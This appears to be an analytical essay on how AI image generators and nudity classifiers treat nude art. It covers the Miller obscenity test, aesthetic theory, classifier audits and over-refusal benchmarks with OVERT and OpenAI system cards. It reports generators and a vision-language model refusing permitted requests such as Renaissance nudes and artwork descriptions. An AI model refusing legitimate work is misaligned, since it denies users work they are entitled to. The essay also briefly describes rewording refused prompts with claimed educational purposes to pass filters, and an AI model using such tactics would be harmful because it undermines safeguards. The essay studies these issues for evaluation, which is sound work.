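Eaton concludes that people cannot tell what a picture is for by looking at it. The evidence is how people received two works by Giulio Romano, a pupil of Raphael. Giulio drew sixteen couples in different sexual positions, and in 1524 the engraver Marcantonio Raimondi published them as prints, *I modi*. Pope Clement VII had the prints destroyed and Marcantonio went to prison. Within a few years Giulio painted similar poses in a large colour fresco for Federico Gonzaga's palace in Mantua. The fresco caused no scandal, though it showed Jupiter's erect penis near the centre.

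The fresco depicted a story from Plutarch in a respected medium, for a small, educated audience. The prints had no story, and anyone with some spare money could buy them. Eaton infers that the prints offended partly because they threatened a privilege of the elite. Some of the supporting evidence is uncertain, since the biographer Giorgio Vasari thought the pope would have punished Giulio too if Giulio had still been in Rome. The comparison between the prints and the fresco is stronger, because the original fresco and copies of the prints survive.

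Correggio's *Leda*, probably a commission from the same Federico, fits Eaton's account well. Khajuraho does not, because its sculptors put sexual scenes on the outer walls of temples. Eaton limits the claim to 16th-century Italy and regrets the essay's European focus. Still, the Italian case is uncomfortable for a provider, because a rule that accepts a photograph of an old master but refuses a home user a new picture of the same scene resembles the distinction between the duke's fresco and the engraver's prints. A provider can answer that it also has to prevent fake nudes of real people, which Marcantonio's customers could not make, but that doesn't justify refusing a picture of Leda, who is a mythical figure.

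### The Miller test

American courts ask a different question. The leading precedent on obscenity, the sexual material that the First Amendment does not protect, is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). The defendant had posted unrequested brochures for explicit books, and a restaurant manager in Newport Beach opened one envelope with his mother. The Court ruled that a state may treat a work as obscene only if it meets three conditions:

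- The average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, meaning a shameful or morbid one.
- The work shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
- The work as a whole lacks "serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value".

A work is obscene only if it meets all three conditions. It can therefore be prurient and offensive and still be protected as serious art, which puts the law closer to Maes than to Levinson. Botticelli's Venus would not meet the second condition, because she is doing nothing sexual. A Leda or a Khajuraho panel might meet it, so its protection would depend on the third. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the Court added that a work's value depends on what a reasonable person would find in it, not on local opinion.

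The words "as a whole" reversed an older English rule, followed by many American courts, under which a book could be found obscene because of isolated passages. They protect a serious novel with one explicit chapter, but they can also work against a publisher, because a little respectable material does not protect the rest. The Court quoted its own earlier remark that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf will not redeem an otherwise obscene book.

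The closest precedent for a single picture is *Kois v. Wisconsin*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1972. An underground newspaper had reported the arrest of one of its photographers for possessing obscene material, and had printed beside the story two small pictures of a nude couple embracing. Wisconsin convicted the publisher, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the pictures were relevant to the article. It declined to decide whether the state could have banned them "by themselves".

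An image generator's output check examines only the image, so it can address at most the second condition of the Miller test. The other two require considering the whole work. The test is also designed for a jury, a finished publication and a right of appeal, whereas a provider decides in seconds. The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies, so a provider may refuse to generate a picture of Leda and the swan that no state could ban.

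### When a machine makes the picture

Maes defines pornography as a representation made to arouse an audience by directing attention to its sexually explicit content. He adapted this from the definition of a British committee on obscenity chaired by the philosopher Bernard Williams. The definition works for Marcantonio and Schiele, but it is hard to apply to a generated Leda because it depends on the maker's intention. The user may have typed four words, the provider had no intention about this particular picture, and nobody has established that the model has intentions of the relevant kind.

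Kieran defends explicit art by pointing to the maker's choices about the angle, the light, the expression on a face and whose point of view the picture favours. If a user types only "Leda and the Swan", the program determines all of these. But a user who writes a page of instructions, rejects forty versions and repaints the face has made many such choices, and a check on the final image would detect none of them. Kieran also allows that a work made only to arouse can turn out to express something, so a lack of artistic intention does not prove that the result isn't art.

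Definitions based on use give a clearer answer. In *What Is Pornography?*, Rea counts something as pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will use it as pornography. A generated picture may be intended for only one person, so the same file could be pornography when one user asks for it and not when another does.

Supporters of considering the user's purpose can cite *Kois*, in which the newspaper's photographs were acceptable because of the article beside them. Similarly, when a teacher asks for a Leda in Correggio's manner, the picture is one part of a lecture, and a provider that judges the picture alone is judging a fragment of an unfinished work. A provider that ignores the purpose still has to judge context. The philosopher Kendall Walton argued that what people notice in a work depends on the category in which they see it. Explicit detail is startling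 in a museum painting and ordinary in pornography. Without a title or a gallery, a classifier has to assign the category by resemblance, and explicit pictures probably resemble pornography more than anything else in its training data. Compared with that guess, even an unverified sentence from the user is useful.

Opponents can argue that a provider cannot test a stated purpose the way a court can. Jurors see the finished work, and witnesses risk punishment if they lie. A provider sees one sentence about a lecture that may never take place, and no company could check such claims one by one. If "for an art history class" gets a picture through, people will soon share the phrase, which will be as easy to add as the quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf and will prove as little. Even an honest purpose doesn't stay attached to the file. Someone can copy the teacher's Leda from the slides to a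 school chat group without a caption, and it then becomes the kind of picture by itself on which the Court declined to rule.

A long, exact request is some evidence that the user wants more than arousal. On Mag Uidhir's account, someone who only wants arousal will settle for any arousing picture, while a lecturer on Correggio needs a Leda with the right composition. However, people can learn to imitate such requests.

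How much weight a provider should give a user's stated purpose depends largely on the harm done if that purpose is a lie. If an adult falsely claims to be a lecturer to get an erotic picture of Leda and the swan, the result shows an invented woman in a scene that museums display. If somebody uploads a photograph of a classmate and asks for a nude "for a life-drawing course", the classmate is harmed. A provider can reasonably let a stated purpose decide a borderline request for Leda or a temple carving, and give it no weight for the photograph.

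## Experiments that ran nudity classifiers on works of art

A classifier that checks finished pictures has no information about a picture's title, its owner or its use in a lecture. Researchers can test how it treats art by running it on pictures of known origin and counting what it flags. Riccio, Curto and colleagues ran the fullest test of this kind in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024), using three classifiers that anyone can download. NudeNet is an open-source model whose developers reported 94.7 per cent accuracy on their own test pictures. OpenNSFW2 is a version of the filter that Yahoo uses. The dating app Bumble trained Private Detector on its own data and then published it.

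The team ran all three classifiers on three sets of pictures. The first came from Don't Delete Art, a campaign for artists whose work social media companies remove. It held 143 works by almost 80 artists, all taken down by platforms, most often Instagram, between 2016 and 2023. About two thirds were photographs or photorealistic drawings. The second set held 3,173 pictures that the online collection WikiArt tags as male or female nudes, nearly half of them from 1900 to 1950. The third, for comparison, held 3,043 pornographic images from 15 Reddit forums, all recent enough that the classifiers' developers had probably not trained on them.

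| Classifier | Censored works flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive towards nudity and no better at distinguishing art from pornography. NudeNet and OpenNSFW2 caught almost the same share of the pornography, but OpenNSFW2 flagged more than four times as many WikiArt nudes. A provider that compared the two only on pornography would find them equally good and might choose OpenNSFW2, which blocks a third of the paintings.

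All three classifiers flagged the censored works far more often than the WikiArt nudes. The team could not say why, but they suggest that the contemporary works look different, or that some famous paintings on WikiArt were already in the classifiers' training data. The selection of the 143 censored works also inflates their rates of 21.5 to 47.9 per cent, because the set includes only works that a platform had removed. The rate for contemporary nude art in general is probably lower.

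Riccio and colleagues labelled every work of art safe and every Reddit picture unsafe, so the correct answer for each picture depended on where it came from. This is a big assumption, because philosophers disagree about such labels. Riccio (2025) calls it a simplification in *Human aesthetics under the representational power of Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that repeats the experiment.

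Suppose that a strict reviewer judged 95 of the WikiArt nudes, or 3 per cent, to be pornography, and that every classifier had flagged all 95. NudeNet's false positive rate would fall from 8.0 to about 5.2 per cent, but OpenNSFW2's only from 35.8 to about 33.8 per cent. The assumption that none of the nudes are pornography could therefore account for a good part of NudeNet's apparent errors but very little of OpenNSFW2's.

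### Women, old paintings and one painter

NudeNet flagged 8.3 per cent of the female nudes on WikiArt and 5.5 per cent of the male ones. Private Detector flagged 7.7 per cent of the female nudes and 4.5 per cent of the male ones, while OpenNSFW2 flagged both at about the same rate. Eighty-one pictures were flagged by all three classifiers, and 75 of those show at least one woman, partly because the collection has four times as many female nudes as male ones.

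The period made more difference, at least for OpenNSFW2. It flagged 50.8 per cent of the female nudes painted before 1800, a group that includes Botticelli's Venus, and 20.6 per cent of those made since 2000. NudeNet's rate for female nudes was highest for the first half of the nineteenth century, at 13.4 per cent. A likely reason is that painters before 1900 usually aimed at lifelike bodies, whereas many twentieth-century nudes could not be mistaken for photographs. The composition may matter too. Among the censored works, those that all three classifiers flagged were about as explicit as those that all three passed, but the flagged ones tended to put the body in the middle with little around it.

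Zinaida Serebriakova painted more of the 81 pictures flagged by all three classifiers than anyone else. They all flagged 11 of her 53 nudes on WikiArt, or 21 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent of the whole collection. They agreed on only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, whose nudes the Paris police objected to at a gallery show in 1917. Serebriakova's nudes are soft and realistic, while Modigliani flattened and stretched the body, so resemblance to a photograph again seems a plausible explanation.

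Riccio and colleagues say the result supports the idea that filters treat some styles more harshly than others. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from one painter whom they singled out after seeing the results. They did not sort the pictures by style or medium, but say that future work could.

### Retraining and a method with text labels

The team next tried to teach the three classifiers about art by fine-tuning them, which means continuing their training on new examples. They trained on most of the WikiArt and Reddit pictures and kept 145 of each for testing. They used the 143 censored works only for testing.

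After retraining, all three classifiers got more than 95 per cent of the held-out WikiArt and Reddit pictures right. Retraining mostly failed on the censored works, and each classifier blocked roughly four in ten of them afterwards. The share that NudeNet passed fell from 65.3 to 64.3 per cent. OpenNSFW2 improved from 52.1 to 57.9 per cent, while Private Detector, which had been the most lenient, fell from 78.5 to 57.9 per cent.

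Riccio and colleagues infer that a picture alone may not contain enough information to separate artistic nudity from pornography, but there is a simpler explanation. Nearly all the art in the training set came from a collection dominated by paintings, and the pornography was presumably photographic, so the easiest rule to learn was that paintings are safe and photographs are not. Two thirds of the censored works were photographs or looked like them. Retraining on art photography as well would test this explanation, but the team did not have enough of it. A provider that retrained a filter on museum paintings might report excellent results and still block most artistic nude photographs.

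The team's other method used CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns pictures and text into embeddings, which lie close together when a picture and a text match. The researchers wrote five labels for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Nude Portraiture", and five for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity" and "Adult Material". They then measured how close each picture was to all ten labels and assigned it to the group it was closer to overall. The method needs no training on nudes, and anyone can change it by rewriting the labels.

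With all ten labels, the method passed 84.7 per cent of the censored works and 97.9 per cent of the WikiArt nudes, and caught 82.8 per cent of the pornography, beating Private Detector on all three measures. NudeNet and OpenNSFW2 caught far more pornography, and a provider worried mainly about explicit pictures might not accept a method that misses 17 in every 100. The team found that none of the missed pictures showed intercourse, and most showed women in refined poses with careful lighting. Someone who didn't know the pictures came from Reddit might well have agreed with the method.

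Riccio and colleagues describe this method as combining images with text, but the ten labels are the same for every picture. The method had no caption, title or artist's name for any particular work, so all its information about each one came from the pixels. Its success therefore counts against their suggestion that the pixels are not enough. The three older classifiers seem to have missed some of the information in the picture. The experiment did not test what a title or caption would add, which would be a more useful result for generators because they always have the user's prompt.

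### How much of what a filter blocks is art

The share of blocked pictures that are works of art depends on what people submit as well as on the error rates. If people submitted 900 nudes like those on WikiArt and 100 pornographic pictures, NudeNet would, at the rates above, block about 72 of the nudes (8.0 per cent) and 96 of the pornographic pictures, so 43 per cent of the blocked pictures would be art. If the 900 nudes were like the censored works, it would block about 312 of them, and the share would rise to about 76 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for the other methods.

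| Method | WikiArt-type nudes blocked, of 900 | Pornography blocked, of 100 | Art as a share of blocks | The share if the art is like the censored works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 72 | 96 | 43% | 76% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 322 | 95 | 77% | 82% |
| Private Detector | 67 | 72 | 48% | 73% |
| CLIP with ten labels | 19 | 83 | 19% | 62% |

The mix of 900 WikiArt nudes to 100 pornographic pictures is invented, and it suits an art school better than the open internet. If the mix were reversed, NudeNet would block 8 of the 100 nudes and 862 of the 900 pornographic pictures, so less than 1 per cent of the blocked pictures would be art. A company could therefore truthfully say that almost everything its filter blocks is pornography, while a museum using the same filter could find that almost half of its blocked pictures are paintings.

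Filters on image generators can also flag mostly safe pictures. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of prompts and pictures from the Discord server where people first tried Stable Diffusion, describes a test that compared a classifier's results with a hand check of 5,000 of the pictures. The classifier caught 97 per cent of the unsafe pictures, but only about 32 per cent of those it flagged were unsafe. The server prohibited unsafe images, so they were probably uncommon, and when unsafe pictures are rare, even a modest error rate makes most flags wrong. These figures cover every kind of picture, not just nudes, and the classifier is four years old.

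### Faces, babies and doughnuts

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three classifiers in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*. The first was the safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion, which flags any picture that comes too close to one of 17 concepts its makers have not disclosed. The second came from LAION, an organisation that compiles huge image collections for training generators, and the third was a network that sorts pictures into five types. The researchers ran all three on more than 22,000 ordinary photographs of people from two research collections and on 11,685 pictures with no people in them. They treated all of these pictures as safe, so every flag counted as a false positive.

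In the collection with more varied web images, LAION's classifier flagged 18.5 per cent of the pictures of women and 0.7 per cent of those of men, although the women were mostly playing sport, eating, posing for a camera or doing similar things. Audits like this are most often quoted for such gaps, but only one classifier produced this one. The Stable Diffusion checker's gap was much smaller, 5.5 against 4.1 per cent, and the other collection showed practically no gap. All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often, but the collections had about eight times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, and Leu and colleagues ask readers to treat that finding with caution.

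The researchers produced heat maps to see which parts of a picture triggered the classifiers. One technique hides random patches of the picture and records how much the score changes. LAION's classifier reacted mainly to faces, especially women's faces, even in a picture where a man beside the woman was wearing much less. The Stable Diffusion checker also flagged sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, presumably because some of its hidden concepts describe shapes.

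Leu and colleagues tested no artworks, but their heat maps are relevant to art. Botticelli's Venus partly covers herself, but that would do little to get her past a filter that reacts to a woman's face. The checker also flagged 9.1 per cent of the photographs of children under 15, against 4.7 per cent of all the photographs in that collection. Many of the children were babies without clothes or in nappies, which adds to the worry about painted Cupids.

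The audit included no pornography, partly because of ethical doubts about collecting it. It therefore cannot show whether LAION's classifier flags so many women because it is badly trained or because someone set a low threshold to miss as little pornography as possible. Riccio's team measured both false positives and false negatives, so their figures are more useful for choosing a filter.

### Private filters and generated pictures

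Both studies used public classifiers, whereas most large providers run private ones. Riccio and colleagues argue that public classifiers are a reasonable substitute because the underlying technology is probably similar. Their results give reason to doubt this, because 55 of the 143 works that platforms had removed passed all three public classifiers. The platforms may have used stricter models or rules, or classifiers may have improved since some of the removals. The Pulitzer Center describes commercial tools that rated pictures of women as more "racy" than pictures of men, so at least the gender gap is not confined to public models.

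Hive sells image moderation to other companies, and its *Visual Moderation* guide defines what each label should catch. The general label for explicit images applies to paintings and drawings as well as photographs. It covers full nudity even where hair or a hand hides the genitals and nipples, so the Venus counts as explicit. Hive also offers a "realistic" label that excludes classical paintings and sculptures, as well as textbook diagrams.

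So a Hive customer can block or allow the Venus by choosing which label to use. Blocking it under the general label would not be a false positive, a possibility that studies leave out when they count all flagged art as error. The exemption for art has odd limits. It does not cover photorealistic art, which counts as photography, so it would exclude many of the works from Don't Delete Art. It also does not cover "non-artistic" drawings such as doodles and graffiti, or nudity in animated pornography. A third label, for sexual activity, has no exemption for art, so it would probably apply to a *yab-yum* painting of any age.

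Bluesky, a social network, uses Hive for several of its automatic labels. According to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), the network's "nudity" label covers fine-art photography, life drawing, naturism and casual selfies by adults, so a user who hides the label to avoid selfies also hides life drawing. Bluesky puts anime characters, furry art (animals with human bodies) and digitally drawn figures with exaggerated sexual features under a separate "sexual-figurative" label. Most filters don't give fan artists a separate category, but this one is still a label for sexual content.

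The rates for WikiArt nudes might be too low or too high for AI-generated images. All the art in Riccio's experiment was made by people, and *UnsafeBench* (2024) found that classifiers trained on real-world images did worse on AI-generated ones, which differ in quality, style and layout. A generated nude "in the manner of Titian" often has smoother skin and more photographic light than a Titian, so if looking like a photograph triggers these filters, they could flag it more often than the original.

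The public classifiers also affect generators through their training data. *MONET* (2026), a large open collection for training image generators, used Private Detector as one of three filters and discarded pictures that scored above a threshold. A filter that flags 7.4 per cent of WikiArt's nudes would remove some paintings from such a collection, although the number depends on the threshold.

### Moderators that read the rules

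Since 2024 many developers have moved from fixed classifiers to vision-language models, which take a picture and written instructions and produce a written answer. In principle, such a model can apply a rule like "paintings and sculptures are allowed" without retraining. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how these models treat nude art, non-Western religious images or drawn nudes separately from other pictures. The closest experiments test whether the models follow a written rule at all.

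In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models Bluesky posts and varying amounts of the network's policy. Models given only the labels' names and short descriptions flagged too many posts. Adding the detailed rules and their exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and brought the decisions closer to those of human reviewers. This suggests that models may be able to apply a written exception for art.

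Even with the full policy, though, Google's Gemini 3.5 agreed with the reviewers on only 55 per cent of the posts it flagged as unsafe in a random sample of 1,000, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 31 per cent. These percentages are shaky because only 27 posts in the sample were unsafe, and those covered every kind of harm. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 also often gave the label "porn" to adult pictures that Google's Gemma 4 labelled "sexual" or "figurative", a difference that would matter to fan artists.

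*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test by keeping the picture the same and changing the rules. It paired each of 265 images with an average of seven or eight sets of rules, so that nearly every image was acceptable under some and forbidden under others. For example, one set might allow exposed nudity in medical teaching, while another, for a family service, bans it everywhere. People got 89 per cent of the cases right, Google's Gemini 3 Flash 74 per cent and GPT-5.4 68 per cent. Llama Guard 4, which Meta built specifically for moderation, got 51 per cent, about what guessing would give.

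Nudity was only one of seven subjects in that test, so its results are weak evidence about paintings in particular. Still, a model that cannot change its verdict when the rule changes will not apply an exception for art, however carefully someone words it. The team's own model, trained on pairs of rules that lead to opposite verdicts on the same picture, reached 78 per cent. This suggests that the weakness comes largely from training and that developers can reduce it.

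Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, tested five policies, from one that permits almost all expression to one that forbids any image of a kiss. The strictest allows art about couples only if their embrace is modest and "non-physical", which would exclude both *yab-yum* images and the Khajuraho sculptures. The paper also compares old and new methods on the sexual images from *UnsafeBench*. NudeNet scored 62.4 out of 100 and the Stable Diffusion filter 78.5, but Qwen2.5, a general vision-language model, scored only 35.5. A model that Piao's team trained for the purpose reached 89.0. Replacing an old filter with a language model therefore does not guarantee better results, even on plainly sexual pictures.

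*Speaking images. A novel framework for the automated self-description of artworks* (2025) is a first-hand account from people working with art. The researchers tried to have a vision-language model write descriptions of artworks in the works' own voice. The model sometimes refused on the ground that it could not promote violence or discrimination. The researchers blamed its guardrail, the safety layer around the model, for ignoring the artistic and historical purpose of their request. They give no refusal rate, and describing an existing picture is a different task from generating a new one.

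The definitions that developers write for the newer systems can rule out art even when the model applies them correctly. In the label guide for *SafeVision* (2025), another moderation model, one class covers all images that show a woman's naked breast. That includes Botticelli's Venus, who has one breast uncovered. The guide has a separate "Adult Cartoon" class for sexual drawings and animation, so erotic fan art at least has its own definition, but it doesn't cover a drawing's purpose or the age of its viewers.

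Such definitions work less well for religious images, which nobody seems to have considered when writing them. *SafeVision*'s class for sex organs includes any "genital-shaped object". Hindus worship the god Shiva in the form of a lingam, a smooth upright pillar. Many scholars have described it as phallic, but many worshippers reject that description. A classifier that applied *SafeVision*'s definition literally could flag a photograph of a temple altar with no human body in it.

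## Tests of how often whole generators refuse acceptable requests

To measure how often a whole generator refuses acceptable requests, researchers send it requests they consider acceptable and count how many produce no picture. A single classifier's error rate does not show this, because a request has to pass every check in turn.

### OVERT

Cheng and colleagues built OVERT from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for testing language models, using only prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. GPT-4o sorted these into nine categories, including privacy, violence and sexual content, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the prompts as image requests. The original prompts on violence and discrimination rarely led to refusals, so Gemini wrote new ones for those two categories.

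The conversion sometimes made a harmless question harmful. For example, a question about how forgery works became a request for an image of someone forging a signature on a cheque. The team therefore had Gemini label every prompt and dropped those it judged harmful. Because Gemini was checking its own work, people also labelled 100 prompts in each category. In every category, they judged more than 92 per cent of the prompts Gemini had passed to be harmless.

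Finally, the team gave each remaining prompt to Chameleon-7B, an open model from Meta, eight times and kept the 4,600 that it refused often enough. This step probably makes refusal rates on OVERT much higher than ordinary users would see, so the set is better suited to comparing generators than to estimating how often people are refused.

The team tested five systems on 200 harmless prompts per category and on about as many harmful counterparts. Two of the five were OpenAI's DALL-E 3, reached through the developer interface and through ChatGPT's website. The team tried fewer prompts on the website because it had to run them by hand.

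| System | Harmless prompts refused, sexual category | Harmful prompts refused, sexual category | Harmless prompts refused, average of nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68.0% | 100.0% | 29.1% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro (Black Forest Labs) | 62.0% | 99.5% | 35.9% |
| DALL-E 3, website | 36.5% | 100.0% | 51.7% |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 34.0% | 98.5% | 18.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with safety checker | 7.5% | 16.5% | 2.0% |

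These figures probably have little to do with nudes. Cheng and colleagues expected a harmless prompt to yield a picture suitable for a general audience, which would rule out most requests for a naked Venus. The harmless prompts in the sexual category seem to mention sexual subjects without asking for sexual pictures, and one trigger word the team discusses is "pornography". Requests for nude art may well be refused more often, since they are closer to what the filters look for, but OVERT's results can't confirm this.

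FLUX1.1 Pro and the DALL-E 3 website refused more of the harmless prompts about illegal activities than of the harmful ones. One of them refused a harmless prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted the paired harmful prompt for a realistic picture of smugglers at work over a map.

The website refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts overall as the developer interface, but the two were almost level on sexual content. The team suspects that OpenAI used the same filters on both, with stricter settings for the public. If so, its filters for sexual content were already about as strict for developers as for the public. The FLUX figure comes from the lowest safety tolerance that Black Forest Labs offers, so customers who chose a looser setting would probably see fewer refusals.

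Across systems and groups of categories, over-refusal and safety rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean that both gave exactly the same order). The team counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused or produced a harmless picture. They call this a fundamental trade-off, but the sexual category gives reason to doubt that it is tight. There, Imagen 3 refused 68 more of the 200 harmless prompts than DALL-E 3's developer interface did, but only about three more of the 200 harmful ones. DALL-E 3 accepted few harmful prompts, and only about one of those led to a harmful picture, so Imagen 3's additional refusals made it very little safer.

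Stable Diffusion refused almost nothing, so its output gives a rough idea of what the stricter systems were preventing. It made a harmful picture from only 6 per cent of the harmless sexual-category prompts. The models differ, so this does not directly measure Imagen, but it suggests that most of Imagen's refusals of these prompts did not prevent a harmful picture.

People often reword a refused prompt, and the team tested this too by having Gemini reword the prompts. In the sexual category, the refusal rate fell from 36.5 to 7.0 per cent on the DALL-E 3 website and from 68.0 to 50.5 per cent for Imagen. But human reviewers found that only 66.2 per cent of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning. Adding a safe context, such as an educational purpose, usually preserved the meaning, while replacing the sensitive word with a vaguer one often lost it.

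### Newer generators and newer tests

The refusal rates in OVERT are out of date because Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs have since released newer generators, but its prompts are still useful. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeEditor*, made pictures from them with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and ran four publicly described filters on the results. The filters wrongly rejected between 0.83 and 31.42 per cent of the acceptable cases. This range is so wide that the choice of filter must matter more than the difficulty of the prompts. The filter with the lowest rate may block hardly anything.

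Zhang and colleagues' own method edits a suspect picture instead of rejecting it, and its rate of mistaken rejections was 0.13 per cent. However, they counted a rejection only if the picture still failed the editor's check after three rounds of changes. A nude Venus that the editor had covered with a robe would not have counted as an error.

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project at Alibaba, counted changed pictures as well as blocked ones. The team had a vision-language model write 10,000 prompts by describing real images, then graded the prompts from 0 to 5 for pornographic content. Some of the harmless prompts are close to the boundary, where false positives are most likely. A conventional pair of filters, one for the prompt and one for the finished picture, blocked between 9.3 and 10.6 per cent of the safe requests, depending on the generator. The team's system, which blocks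 the worst prompts and quietly alters the doubtful ones, blocked or noticeably changed only 2.6 to 4.5 per cent.

The alteration works on the prompt's embeddings. The system calculates a cleaned version of each word by removing whatever it shares with a list of forbidden concepts, and then mixes the two:

new word = (1 − γ) × original + γ × cleaned

Here γ is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the word's estimated risk. The 13 concepts on the pornography list include "Exposed breasts" and "Full frontal nudity". In the examples Wang and colleagues show for this category, the same people appear with clothes added. A request for a nude Venus would probably count as doubtful under this scheme, so dressing her would improve the system's score. The low disturbance rate is encouraging for people who ask for swimmers or statues in togas, but it is probably of little use to artists who want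 nudes.

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested edits to uploaded pictures. They combined 660 images with nine standard instructions and sent all 5,940 pairs to generators from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. They report that Google's blocked 14.0 per cent of the harmless edits and OpenAI's 11.5 per cent. For ordinary changes and requests to hide sensitive details in safe pictures, the rates were about 11 and 7 per cent. When users asked to obscure or anonymise something in an unsafe picture, both systems refused about one time in five, although such an edit makes the picture less harmful. Google's rate was 3.6 per cent on 200 everyday photographs, so a risky theme alone seems to raise the refusal rate.

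The generators treated sexual pictures more strictly than any other kind. Google's generator allowed 24.4 per cent of edits to unsafe sexual images and OpenAI's 14.8 per cent, compared with more than half of edits to unsafe images in general. Google's generator refused edits to safe pictures from the sexual category no more often than edits to other safe pictures. But Yang and colleagues chose the safe images with the lowest risk scores and the unsafe ones with the highest, which leaves out the middle range, where most painted nudes would fall. They also count a refusal to brighten an unsafe sexual picture as a success. A curator cleaning up a scan of an erotic engraving would call that over-refusal, and OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec partly supports that view.

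*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of stereotypes, found gaps on subjects that ought to be safe. It used plain descriptions of scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned 99.7 per cent of the pictures, but Google's Nano Banana 2 returned only 78.8 per cent. Most of the failures were on prompts about race, religion and profession. Race and profession would be expected to rank high because they supplied most of the prompts. Religion supplied only 67 of the 1,831 scenes, which suggests that prompts about religion failed unusually often. Some of the missing pictures may have been technical failures rather than refusals.

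The evidence closest to art is older. *CuRe* (2025) tested how well generators depict the world's cultures, with 50 items in each of six subject areas and four ways of phrasing each request. DALL-E 3 made 78.5 per cent of the requested pictures of art, compared with about 95 to 98 per cent for architecture, celebrations, fashion and food. The rate was lower only for pictures of people, at 33.5 per cent. Stable Diffusion 1.5 blocked 4.8 per cent of its art pictures and 0.2 per cent of its architecture pictures. Its safety checker looks mainly for sexual content, so the most likely cause of the difference is nudity or something resembling it. The cause is less clear for DALL-E 3, because its filters covered many other subjects.

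### OpenAI's scores for unsafe output and over-refusal

Providers can run such tests on their own systems with full knowledge of the rules, as OpenAI did in March 2025 for ChatGPT's built-in image generator. It asked outside testers to try to break the safeguards and turned thousands of their conversations into automated tests. A grading program then measured the share of cases without unsafe output and the share without over-refusal.

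OpenAI used 364 human-written tests for erotic content. With only the checks on prompts and pictures, the safety score was 0.971 and the score for avoiding over-refusal was 0.912. When the chat model could also refuse, safety rose to 0.979 and the score for avoiding over-refusal fell to 0.884.

OpenAI does not specify whether both scores cover all 364 tests. If they do, the chat model would have reduced unsafe results from about 11 to 8 but raised wrongful refusals from about 32 to 42. On the 927 tests that a program wrote, it would have stopped two unsafe pictures and 15 acceptable ones. A few grading mistakes could change a difference of two or three pictures, but the increases in wrongful refusals are larger and appear in both sets.

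Refusing ten paintings to block three pictures seems reasonable if the three were fake nudes of real people, but excessive if they were erotic pictures of invented adults. OpenAI grouped erotic imagery with sexual deepfakes under a single heading, so nobody outside the company can tell which kind they were.

OpenAI designed a third set of tests to resemble everyday use across all its safety categories. In these tests, the chat model's refusals raised the safety score from 0.929 to 0.932 and lowered the score for allowing acceptable requests from 0.996 to 0.993. The system therefore refused about 0.7 per cent of acceptable requests, compared with 11.6 per cent in the human-written erotic tests. A customer who saw only the first figure would probably not expect the second. The equivalent figure for violent, abusive or hateful images was higher, at 20.5 per cent, and the chat model caused most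 of those refusals.

OpenAI's 2026 system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April) and Images 2.5 (September) don't give the rate at which the generators refuse acceptable requests. In April the company tested Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and graders found that 685 of the results broke the rules (OpenAI, *System Card*, 2026). The check on pictures caught 598 of these and the check on prompts caught 529. Together they caught 658, leaving 27 that users would have seen.

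The remaining 2,427 pictures were acceptable, but the card does not give the number of these that the checks would have blocked. That number would have been the closest thing in the card to a false positive rate, although an acceptable picture made from a prompt meant to break the rules is not quite the same as an innocent request. The prompt check added little on its own, since it caught only 60 bad pictures that the picture check had missed. A provider that wanted to stop blocking a Venus because of the prompt's wording alone could use numbers like these to estimate how many more bad pictures would get through.

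Alibaba's researchers published the disturbance rates for InGuard, but those describe a system running on open-weight models, not the company's commercial service. Yang and colleagues found that 4.7 per cent of harmless edits failed on the commercial service, always with an error message and never with an explicit refusal. The figures for Google's generators above also come from outside testers, who had to guess at Google's rules. OpenAI's March 2025 scores are less independent, because the company wrote the policy, chose the tests and built the grader.

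### Blocked or redirected

In the September card, OpenAI sorted the results of its hostile test prompts by whether the generator produced a safe picture, the safeguards blocked the request, or an unsafe picture reached the user. The table gives selected results for Sunburst, the first of the two models behind Images 2.5.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
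| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Other, including religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |

The percentages in the sexual row fit a set of 193 prompts, on which the first model would have produced one unsafe picture, the second model, Flare, two, and Images 2.0 four. OpenAI says none of the differences shown in unsafe pictures is statistically significant.

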